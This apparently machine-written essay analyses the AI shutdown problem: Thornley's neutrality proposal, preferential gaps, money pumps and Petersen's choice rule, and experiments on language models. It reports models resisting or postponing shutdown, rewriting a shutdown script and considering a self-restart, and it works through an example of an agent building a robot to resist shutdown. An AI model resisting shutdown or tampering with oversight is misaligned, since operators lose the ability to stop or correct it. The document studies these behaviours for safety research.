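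In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad objects to how the theorem treats requests, not to backward induction. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than not but drops it when told to. In his view, the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent may expect better results from shutting down. The request also changes the agent's options, because preventing a button press now means defying a request. An agent that respects human wishes would care about that, which violates the third premise.

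The point about evidence does not refute the theorem, because the theorem's other half covers an agent that comes to prefer shutdown. The point about respect identifies a premise that could fail, but Thornley doubts that designers could rely on that respect. They can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it could also mislead people, make threats or build a decoy button. An agent trained against each trick may learn a list of forbidden acts instead of a general aversion to interfering with shutdown. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large prize. Thorstad responds that designers need to train this aversion by hand only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which nobody has shown.

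That reply is fair for catastrophes, which are his subject. It helps less with the database agent, whose operators may want to stop it for a routine reason that gives it no evidence of danger. The agent also reads the shutdown note at step 50, ten steps before anyone asks it for anything.

### Preferential gaps

Thornley's second theorem explains why a useful agent will usually have a preference about when it is shut down. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, so that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, in both short and long runs. If each run can yield from 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the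 other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a motive to interfere with the shutdown button.

His third theorem implies that a patient agent will also sacrifice something to interfere with its shutdown. If it would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it would give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, which allows an agent to have preferential gaps. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains after some small improvement to one of the options. For example, someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer offers slightly more money. Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

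He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one complete course an episode could take, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under this rule, the database agent may prefer moving 900 records to moving 800 if both runs end at step 60. But it has no preference between moving 800 records in a run that ends at step 60 and moving 1,000 in a run that ends at step 100, and it would still have none if the shorter run moved 900.

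### Why the agent doesn't toss a coin over resisting

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths need not choose at random between accepting shutdown and resisting it, because outside a laboratory neither option fixes the length. Resistance can fail, and people may decide not to shut down an agent that would have let them. A competent agent gives every length at least a tiny probability whatever it does, because an agent that updates by conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. Accepting and resisting are therefore "same-length lotteries", which give some chance to exactly the same lengths.

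The proof first shows that the agent has preferences only between lotteries of this kind. If two lotteries have no length in common, the agent doesn't prefer any outcome of one to any outcome of the other, so it has no reason to prefer either lottery. Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to deal with. In the following table, the three cases are equally likely, and each entry gives the money earned and the length of the run.

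| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent prefers A's result to B's in the first two cases and has no preference in the third. If that were enough for it to prefer A to B, the same rule would make it prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, so its preferences would be circular. Thornley assumes that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in clear cases like these, and concludes that an agent without circular preferences has no preferences between such lotteries.

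His next premise is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

Together these steps give the condition he calls Neutrality. Between two same-length lotteries, X and Y, the agent reliably chooses X if X is at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one. Roughly, the agent never gives up something it values to change when it will be shut down.

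Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but has a 90% chance of staying on to make two.

| | Total if shut down early | Total if it stays on | Chance of staying on | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
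| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, so it allows shutdown.

In general, a neutral agent won't resist shutdown if, for every way of resisting, it has some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for each length of time it might run, and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, because the agent could spend the time and energy that resistance takes on its goal instead. The condition applies to a choice after any history, including one that a fault produced, as long as the agent still has these preferences and resistance still takes time or energy. An agent may still block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut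 it down.

### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which each option is better for some length. Suppose one option earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 at the next step. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second if it doesn't. For such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. In the July 2026 version of his paper, the agent gives each lottery the score

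score(X) = u(X given length 1) + u(X given length 2) + …

and reliably chooses the one with the higher score. Here u is expected utility, and the sum runs over all the lengths that have some probability. An ordinary expected-utility agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length, given its choice. The neutral agent leaves those probabilities out. In the example, the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

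The sum makes sense only if the value of a dollar is measured on the same scale in short and long runs. Designers set that scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles across run lengths. They can choose a scale that makes the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely, but whatever scale they choose, the agent acts as if it couldn't change the odds of early shutdown.

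The proof turns the harder comparison into two easy ones. Write the investment as (0, 3) and the quick dollar as (1, 1). The agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.8) by Neutrality. Because of the common scale, it is indifferent to moving 1.2 from the second length to the first in a lottery where both lengths are equally likely, so it is indifferent between (0, 2.8) and (1.2, 1.6). It prefers (1.2, 1.6) to (1, 1), again by Neutrality, so it prefers the investment to the quick dollar by transitivity.

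The safety result can fail if the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose the paperclip agent would take surviving after resisting shutdown as a sign of its own power, and so would expect to make 10 paperclips afterwards instead of two. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so a Neutrality+ agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a feeble attempt, which in his illustration raises its chance of staying on from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects agents to be more uncertain about people than about themselves, so surviving after cooperating would raise their expectations more than surviving after resisting.

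### A robot that resists on the agent's behalf

A neutral agent can also have a reason to manage the news, the fault that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. In Thornley's adaptation of their example, an agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps. Before the second step, a coin toss tells it whether a third step would earn $3 (good news) or nothing (bad news). (Thornley's heads and tails change places partway through, so this report doesn't use them.) After bad news, the agent is certain to stay on for the third step, but after good news there is an 80% chance that people shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown after good news, which reduces that chance to 20%.

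| | Bad news, stays on | Good news, shut down | Good news, stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total earned | $2 | $2 | $5 |
| Probability without the robot | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability with the robot | 50% | 10% | 40% |

If the agent is shut down before the third step, it has earned $2 either way. The average for runs that include the third step is

without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5

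with the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 3.33.

The scores are 4.5 without the robot and 5.33 with it, so the agent builds the robot if doing so uses no resources. The robot raises the average for long runs by shifting more of the good outcomes into those runs.

Once the good news has arrived, the agent no longer counts the bad-news runs. It now expects to earn another $1 if shut down early and another $4 if it stays on. Resisting at a cost of c lowers these to 1 − c and 4 − c, so the agent rejects resistance at any positive cost. Thornley notes that neutral agents violate the independence axiom, and Hammond's argument implies this kind of reversal when such agents re-plan.

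Thornley doesn't calculate how expensive the robot has to be before the agent leaves it alone. The following figures extend his example and are not in his paper. If the robot costs b at the first step, both averages fall by b, and building it scores 5.33 − 2b. That beats 4.5 when b is below about 0.42. The agent could also plan to do the resisting itself after good news, at a cost of r at the second step. This plan scores

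(2 − r) + (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × (5 − r)) / 0.9 = 5.33 − 1.44r,

which beats 4.5 when r is below about 0.58. Suppose both costs are 0.30 and these are the agent's only options. The robot scores 4.73, and the plan to resist in person scores 4.90.

| Agent | Before the news | After good news |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Plans to resist in person | Resists |
| Naive | Plans to resist in person | Drops the plan and leaves the button alone |
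| Sophisticated | Foresees that it won't resist, so builds the robot | Leaves the button alone, but the robot resists |

For these agents, re-planning protects the guarantee, which fails when an agent commits to an earlier plan. An agent that chooses afresh after the news about its shutdown never resists shutdown itself, whatever it planned. A resolute agent does resist, and so would an updateless one. A sophisticated agent is safe only if it has no commitment device, such as a robot that resists on its behalf, that takes few enough resources to be worth using. Once such a robot exists, the agent won't spend resources to dismantle it, because that would also be spending resources to change when it is shut down.

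Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, mainly because building a robot takes resources and people can make such commitments more expensive. In his example, a robot that costs $1 isn't worth building. But the price needed to deter the agent rises with the stakes. If the good news were worth $30 instead of $3, the agent would pay up to about $4.17 for the robot, which is more than it earns in its first two steps.

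He also argues that people would notice. A neutral agent doesn't mind raising its chance of immediate shutdown, so it won't accept extra costs for secrecy. Given a choice between a hidden robot with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown and a slightly cheaper visible one with a 99% chance, it builds the visible one. This reply depends on how the operators respond. If they would take the robot away and let the agent carry on, the agent would lose the robot's benefit without being shut down, so it has a reason to hide the robot as long as building and hiding it cost less than 0.42 in total.

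Thornley's last reply is that an agent that can easily commit itself would probably make a fairly harmless commitment to shut down at once after all but the very best news. The coin example supports him. A device that ends the run before the third step in 99% of bad-news cases scores 6.86, while the robot scores 5.33. Adding the robot to the device raises the score only to 6.96, so the agent would give up at most about 0.05 for the robot. People could still shut such an agent down, though they might not get much work out of it because it would quit so often.

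### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function that teaches an agent to choose its length at random. The agent runs through the same small grid world many times and collects coins. In one grid a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

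λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a counts how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. The factor with λ rewards variety. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has just made two short runs gets 0.9 times the basic reward for a third short run and 1.11 times for a long one.

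The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between run lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy picks each run length equally often and then collects as much as possible in the time available. In experiments, simple agents learned to do both, and they didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well.

Each of those agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained larger neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids they hadn't seen in training. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the episode length it chose. Neutrality is 1 if the agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths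 and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

| Agent and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, new | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, new | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, ordinary | 1.000 | 0 |
| Language model, new | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the other agents from overfitting. An agent that split its runs 79 to 21 would score about 0.74 on neutrality, so the grid-world agents fell well short of the near-optimal neutrality that Thorstad attributes to them. The language model came much closer, choosing the long route with the larger coin 436 times in 1,000 test questions and the short route with the smaller coin 564 times. The ordinary version of the model chose the long route every time.

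Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models 100 scenarios in which they could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward overall, but for any given episode length, leaving oversight intact offered more. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the retrained one 47%.

This is a large drop, but 47% is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. By Thornley's argument, a neutral agent should never choose to influence the overseer here, because the other option is better given each length. The model seems to have learned to choose at random when lengths differ, but not the condition that is supposed to follow from doing so. Cullen and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether agents trained this way satisfy Neutrality+. The grid worlds also contain no news to manage and no robot to build,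 so results from them don't bear on the coin example.

### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents perform badly. In his version of the grid world, a run lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the designers add a thousand more coins that it could collect in the longer run. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. The mistake is ignoring that paying makes jail less likely.

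Thornley discusses a similar case, in which you can pay someone $10 to protect your car. Paying makes sense because you would rather lose the $10 and find your windscreen intact than keep the money and find it smashed. A neutral agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. That defends the agent's reasoning, but its users still lose the coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

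Neutral agents choose randomly between lengths mostly in grid worlds, where the button always works. In deployment, a neutral agent would choose reliably but disregard its own chances of staying on, which can also lead to bad choices. In Thornley's example, an agent earns money for its user. Honest work brings in $1 and leaves a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100. Theft brings in $2 and leaves a 1% chance. The user can expect $100 from work and $3 from theft, but the agent steals, because theft brings in $1 more whether it is shut down early or stays on.

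He replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about the law, and if they lower the value of the stolen money from 2 to 0, it works honestly. But they learn what to correct only after the agent has done it. That is tolerable for a $2 theft, but much less so for something they can't reverse.

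## Preferential gaps and the threat of money pumps

Thornley's proposal works only if the agent keeps its preferential gaps as long as it runs. Decision theorists have long argued that gaps expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of choices that leave it with something worse than it could have had. An agent capable enough to notice this might fill in its missing preferences, and would then have a preference about when people shut it down.

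### Two swaps that lose 100 records

Suppose the operators have scheduled the database agent for run A, in which it moves 900 records and stops at step 60. They offer to swap A for run B, in which it moves 1,000 records and stops at step 100. If the agent accepts, they later offer run A-minus, in which it moves 800 records and stops at step 60.

```
start ---+--- keep A
         |
         +--- swap for B ---+--- keep B
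                            |
                            +--- swap for A-minus
```

The agent prefers A to A-minus because the runs are equally long and A moves more records. It has no preference between B and either of the others. It may therefore swap A for B, and then B for A-minus, and end up moving 100 fewer records without acting against its preferences. If it chooses at random each time, this happens in a quarter of episodes. An agent that was exactly indifferent between A and B would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer B to A-minus.

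This tree, called the single-souring money pump, permits a loss but doesn't force one, since the agent could keep A or keep B. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen shows that when outcomes are certain, no pump can force a loss on an agent whose preferences never run in a circle, even if the agent doesn't look ahead. But designers of a capable agent would also want to rule out losses that are possible but not forced.

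In this tree, a sophisticated agent refuses the first swap because it foresees that it would then swap B for A-minus and end up with A-minus instead of A. But Gustafsson shows that sophisticated agents with preferential gaps can still lose in other trees. Suppose the agent can take A-minus now or wait for a choice between A and B. If it predicts that it would pick B, it is effectively choosing between A-minus and B, and it may take A-minus even though it could have had A.

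### Would a capable agent fill in its preferences?

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences are complete. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, instead predicts that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete their preferences.

Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. They value three of the toppings as follows:

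| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Both could gain by giving up these vetoes.

The terms of the deal matter, because giving up both vetoes completely can leave one of them worse off. Suppose they expect 40 offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and 100 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Without any vetoes, David would gain 80 from the swaps to anchovy and lose 100 from the swaps away from it. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of 40% and the pair can expect 40 swaps of each kind. The net effect is that 40 mushroom pizzas are replaced with pepperoni,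 they eat anchovy as often as before, and each gains 40.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Every preferential gap fits this description. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable.

In the shutdown case, the two friends correspond to two parts of one agent. One part cares about runs in which people press the button, and the other about runs in which they don't. Wentworth worries that these parts would make a similar deal, leading the agent to sometimes cause a press and sometimes prevent one. Thornley's robot, which shifts good outcomes into long runs, seems to behave as if its parts had made such a deal.

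Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and point out a tension in it. The friends look ahead when they make the deal but not when they consider a swap. Their behavior could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer or training process sets in advance. But a designer can also choose to leave the preferential gaps in place.

The pizza argument also depends on an agent with a preferential gap always refusing to swap, whereas the money pump depends on the agent being free to swap. An agent that chooses whole plans need not always refuse or swap freely.

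### Petersen's rule

In the money pump, the agent can follow one of three plans: keep A, take B and keep it, or take B and swap it for A-minus. The third is worse than the first, so a resolute agent picks one of the other two and sticks to it. This is less demanding than drinking Kavka's toxin, because an agent that holds B has no preference between B and A-minus, and so doesn't act against a preference by refusing the swap.

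Thornley suggests a simple policy for such agents, which is never to choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies a similar idea to plans. The agent may follow a plan at a given step if

- (a) no plan still open to it is better, and
- (b) no plan that was open to it earlier was better.

After the swap to B, keeping B and taking A-minus both satisfy (a). But taking A-minus fails (b), because the agent could have done better by keeping A at the start. So the agent keeps B.

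For (a), Petersen adapts a test for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent removes every option it ranks below another, then every option it considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The extra removals matter only if preferences aren't transitive, so they make no difference to Thornley's agents.

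Petersen asks whether agents that use the rule can end up following a plan that was worse than another they could have chosen. His answer is no for all three types, under different conditions:

| Agent | When the result holds |
|---|---|
| Naive | When the agent knows what each action leads to, or is uncertain but the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | Under certainty or uncertainty, even if the chance of an event does depend on later plans |
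| Resolute | Under certainty or uncertainty, because it never adopts such a plan |

The naive agent can re-plan at every step because a continuation is acceptable at a later step if and only if the full plan was acceptable at the start. The condition on probabilities excludes problems such as Counterfactual Mugging. Petersen notes that naive agents with complete preferences need the same condition.

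Sophisticated agents have a different problem, because they reason backwards from the end of the decision tree, and at a gap there is no single best choice to predict. The usual fix is to solve the tree once for each choice the agent might make at the gap, then compare the solutions. Petersen proves that with this fix, an agent can still incur a loss if it uses only Bradley's test, but not if it uses Dynamic Strong Maximality.

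Under these conditions, the guarantee therefore still holds after the agent re-plans if every acceptable plan leaves the shutdown button alone. A proof about only one acceptable plan gives less assurance, because the agent may switch to another when it re-plans.

The rule also depends on the agent's memory. An agent that has lost its record of turning down A could take A-minus after all, then repeat the cycle and end up with something worse. The PhilPeople abstract for another paper by Petersen, the forthcoming *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, describes a search for the most permissive rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

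### Trammelling

An agent might avoid money pumps only by coming to act as if its preferences were complete, a worry Petersen calls trammelling. In the money pump, for example, the agent always keeps B when offered A-minus, as if it preferred B.

Petersen argues that this isn't trammelling if the agent knew the whole tree from the start. It chose among A, B and A-minus, and A-minus was never acceptable. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't show it prefers water.

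This changes if the agent discovers new options. Suppose it chose B over A without knowing that A-minus would come up later. Petersen extends his rule to this case by having the agent also reject anything worse than an option it could have had before the discovery. The agent then reliably keeps B when offered A-minus, although it has no preference between them and never compared all three options at the start. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling. Operators could see it as reluctance to stop at step 60.

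Petersen proves limits on how far trammelling can go. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling. If new outcomes appear, the limit depends on how the options divide into groups. The agent can compare any two options in the same group, but it cannot compare options from different groups. Under Thornley's proposal, options with the same run length form a group. Petersen shows that the agent always remains free to choose between the best options of different groups, however many choices it has faced. The proof requires transitive preferences and does not cover chance events.

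This bound guarantees freedom of choice for only one of the 36 pairs of short and long runs in Thornley's fact-finding example, the pair in which both runs yield 5 facts. The gaps in the other pairs may also survive, depending on which options the agent has turned down.

### Acceptable plans and actual behaviour

In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that Petersen is protecting the wrong thing, because operators care about what the agent does once it has picked a plan, not about which plans were acceptable beforehand. As he understands the rule, the agent could pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then actively stop the operators from changing that outcome. He thinks Petersen has only moved all the trammelling to the first step.

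Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans doesn't make an agent shutdownable. He thinks it matters because it shows that the agent doesn't mind which of those plans it follows, and so has no reason to shift probability from one to another. Picking B once doesn't show that the agent prefers B, since it might pick A if offered the same options again. The remaining parts of Thornley's proposal then have to ensure that the agent doesn't interfere with the shutdown button.

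Reversing the money pump makes Wentworth's worry more concrete. Suppose the agent starts with A-minus and can swap it for B, and then B for A. Keeping A-minus is unacceptable because the plan that ends with A is better, so the agent always makes the first swap, from a run that stops at step 60 to one that stops at step 100. Petersen can reply that the agent may still end with either A or B and has no reason to favour one. That reply does little to address the worry if the agent makes the first swap by disabling a timer and then stays with B.

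Thornley answers that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. His paperclip agent already prefers allowing shutdown, which is better for it at either run length. Even if it came to favour two paperclips in a long run over one in a short run, it would still allow shutdown, because its choice never depended on comparing runs of different lengths.

He adds that the agent is unlikely to face that comparison. It would have to be certain how long each run would last and later become uncertain again, which cannot happen if it updates by conditioning.

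This is a good answer as long as resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some run length and better off at none. But an agent with spare computing time overnight might be able to block its shutdown button without slowing its work. Allowing shutdown would then be no better than resisting it at any run length, so the agent would have no existing preference for allowing shutdown that trammelling could leave intact.

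### Does avoiding money pumps commit the agent to resist?

Resolute choice blocks the money pump, but in Thornley's coin example it also makes the agent resist shutdown after good news. If agents with preferential gaps could avoid losses only by being resolute in that sense, avoiding those losses would make them less safe. Petersen leaves the implications of his rule for Thornley's proposal to later work, so the rest of this section is inference from their two accounts.

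To avoid the money pump, the agent has to refuse A-minus, which it can do without acting against a preference because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. But to resist after good news, it has to act against a preference, because by then it would rather leave the button alone.

Condition (a) of Petersen's rule therefore rules out resisting. Read literally, condition (b) also rules out leaving the button alone, because before the news that plan scored 4.5 and the plan to resist scored 4.90. The agent would then have no acceptable plan. But Petersen describes (b) as a way of choosing among plans that already satisfy (a), and he stresses that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. On that reading, the agent leaves the button alone.

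His theorems don't cover this case. For uncertain outcomes, they assume that preferences between plans stay the same as the agent moves through the tree, and that a plan's value is a probability-weighted average across contingencies. Thornley's neutral agents satisfy neither assumption, because the news reverses their preference about resisting and they score plans without using the probabilities of different run lengths.

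As a result, a neutral agent can still take a sure loss while following Petersen's rule. Suppose resisting in person requires a tool that costs 0.05 at the first step. Resisting still costs 0.30 after the news, and the robot still costs 0.30 at the start. The tool reduces the agent's earnings by 0.05 at both run lengths, so it lowers the score by 0.10.

| Agent | What it does | Score at the start |
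|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys the tool and resists after good news | 4.80 |
| Naive, with Petersen's rule | Buys the tool, then leaves the button alone | 4.40 |
| Sophisticated, with Petersen's rule | Builds the robot | 4.73 |

The naive agent never interferes with its shutdown, but it pays for a tool it will never use and ends up 0.05 poorer however the coin lands. The loss comes from violating the independence axiom, not from the gap between short and long runs, so changes other than filling in the gap could also make the agent less safe. Training that rewarded the agent for avoiding such losses might make it resolute, and it would then resist shutdown directly. If training made it sophisticated instead, it would build the robot.

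The sophisticated agent is safe if the robot costs more than about 0.42. It then neither builds the robot nor buys the tool, and it scores 4.5 by leaving the button alone. For this agent, the designers have to make advance commitments expensive before the news arrives.

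## Language-model agents told mid-task that they will be shut down

Language-model agents come with no proof like those examined so far. The nearest thing to a guarantee is either a disposition that developers train into the model, as Cullen and colleagues tried to do with neutrality, or an instruction given at the start, such as "if someone tells you to stop, stop".

A language model also chooses each action afresh, based on the record of the episode so far, which includes its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. A plan it made at step 0 can influence step 50 only through that record. Experimenters can therefore give a model an instruction about shutdown, let it work, tell it partway through that it will be shut down, and see whether it still follows the instruction.

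### A quiz that ends early

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, each of which the models fetched by running a command. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

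In those runs, the models were told to finish the problems but not to accept shutdown, so they had no earlier commitment to break. In the more relevant runs, the experimenters told the models beforehand to comply. That instruction works like part of a policy, since it specifies in advance how the model should respond to the shutdown message. It cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the experimenters added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

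Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that unclear instructions could explain the behaviour. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that shutdown took priority and that the way to comply was to keep running the command. The models stopped resisting, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable model. They also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had finished the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most strongly.

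A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, supports both sides' figures on a small scale. With an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, against 23% in the original experiment. With DeepMind-style instructions it never resisted. (Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little evidence in the experiment that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. The experiment involved one harmless task, most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from one model, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the models DeepMind tested. That conclusion about catastrophes seems right. But a designer who relies on an instruction still has a problem, because a change of wording moved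 Grok 4's resistance rate from 67% to 2%, and the designer has to test each wording to find out whether it works.

### Newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models. They cut recordings of agents doing programming work at random points, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. They made 63,000 requests, using 50 tasks from each of three collections, six wordings and ten positions. The table gives the share of requests that each model failed to obey on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and in recordings of real developers' sessions.

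| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

These rates are mostly far below those from the quiz, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. Here the model gets a direct order and an explicit way to obey it.

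Some of the disobedience without a signature check looks like reasonable caution. When Biyani and colleagues planted a fake request in data that the agent had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in only one. But in the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was valid. In one benchmark run, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In another, it was ordered to stop for lack of budget and treated the order as a reason to work faster.

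The effect of the request's timing differed between the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software bugs to fix, failures rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, as more responses claimed that the task was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

In Carey and Everitt's terms, the method estimates obedience under intervention but not vigilance, because the experimenters insert the request themselves. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The agents also could not tamper with the shutdown mechanism. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek-funded audit by Concordia AI found such tampering in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails.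 That is well above the same model's rates in the table, though the audit also used scripted scenarios.

A case from real use closely resembles the database agent's. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal OpenAI model was assisting a researcher when it read in a chat thread that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but decided against it. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new setup. The OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams didn't regard this as misalignment, but said that models preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A sophisticated agent would also use the time between learning of a shutdown and the shutdown itself,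 but ShutdownMod's requests to stop at once leave no such time.

### Drift over long tasks

An agent can also abandon its instructions gradually, without being told anything new. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In one version, the model had to pursue profits until the fund had grown enough, then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. It bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, but in the hardest ones it kept some holdings it should have sold.

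Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift went away. When they instead replaced only the model's side of the exchange with random sentences, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions rather than losing track of a distant instruction, although most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

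*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with models from 2025. Under pressure from emails and news reports, the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that its budget included the stocks it already held.

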